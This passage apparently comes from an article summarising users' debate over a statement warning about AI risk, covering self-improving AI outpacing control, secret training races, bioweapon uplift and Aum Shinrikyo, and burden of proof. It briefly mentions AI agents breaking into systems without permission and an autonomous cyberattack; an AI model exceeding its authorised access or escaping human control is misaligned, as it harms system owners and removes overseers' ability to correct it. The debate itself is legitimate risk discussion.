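Some other arguments reflected AI's progress. Users debated the main danger in the statement, that AI systems designing their successors would improve too fast for anyone to control. One user doubted this because language models were hitting diminishing returns, a poor argument during the summer that Axios described. Others told the signatories to resign if they were so worried. A user replied that somebody else would do the work if one person quit, and compared AI to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments had agreed to ban. Another pointed out that banned emissions from China had resumed around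 2012, gone unnoticed until 2018, and stopped by 2020. The ban worked in the end, but a lab could finish many training runs if it raced in secret for six years.

The most detailed exchange was about biological weapons. One user argued that instructions from a chatbot would not make an amateur dangerous, because laboratory work takes skill and mistakes with lethal pathogens can be fatal. The same user described Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s with trained scientists and a lot of money. Another user replied that experts were the bigger worry, since AI might let one person do what had previously taken a team. Aum's history doesn't resolve that worry, because the group was working before AI could provide any of the help it needed.

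In July 2026 some users argued that the burden of proof was on the people giving the warning, a point none of the five opinions in the 2025 thread had mentioned. One wrote that every technology in history had attracted claims of existential risk that never came true. Others objected that most of those claims came from people who didn't understand the technology, whereas the AI warnings came from people building it, as the warnings about nuclear weapons had. One user noted that nobody could ever cite a technology that had killed everyone, because no one would have survived to cite it.

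As evidence, one sceptic wanted scientists without shares in AI companies to show that someone with a year of high-school chemistry, an Amazon account and a ChatGPT subscription could make a weapon ten times deadlier than a mass shooting. Researchers could test parts of this with harmless substitutes, but they can't run a similar test of whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Direct proof of that could only arrive too late, so it is more reasonable to ask for evidence of smaller failures, such as AI agents that break into systems without permission. One user suspected that news of an autonomous cyberattack had helped prompt the statement, and outsiders can investigate such an attack without trusting the signatories.
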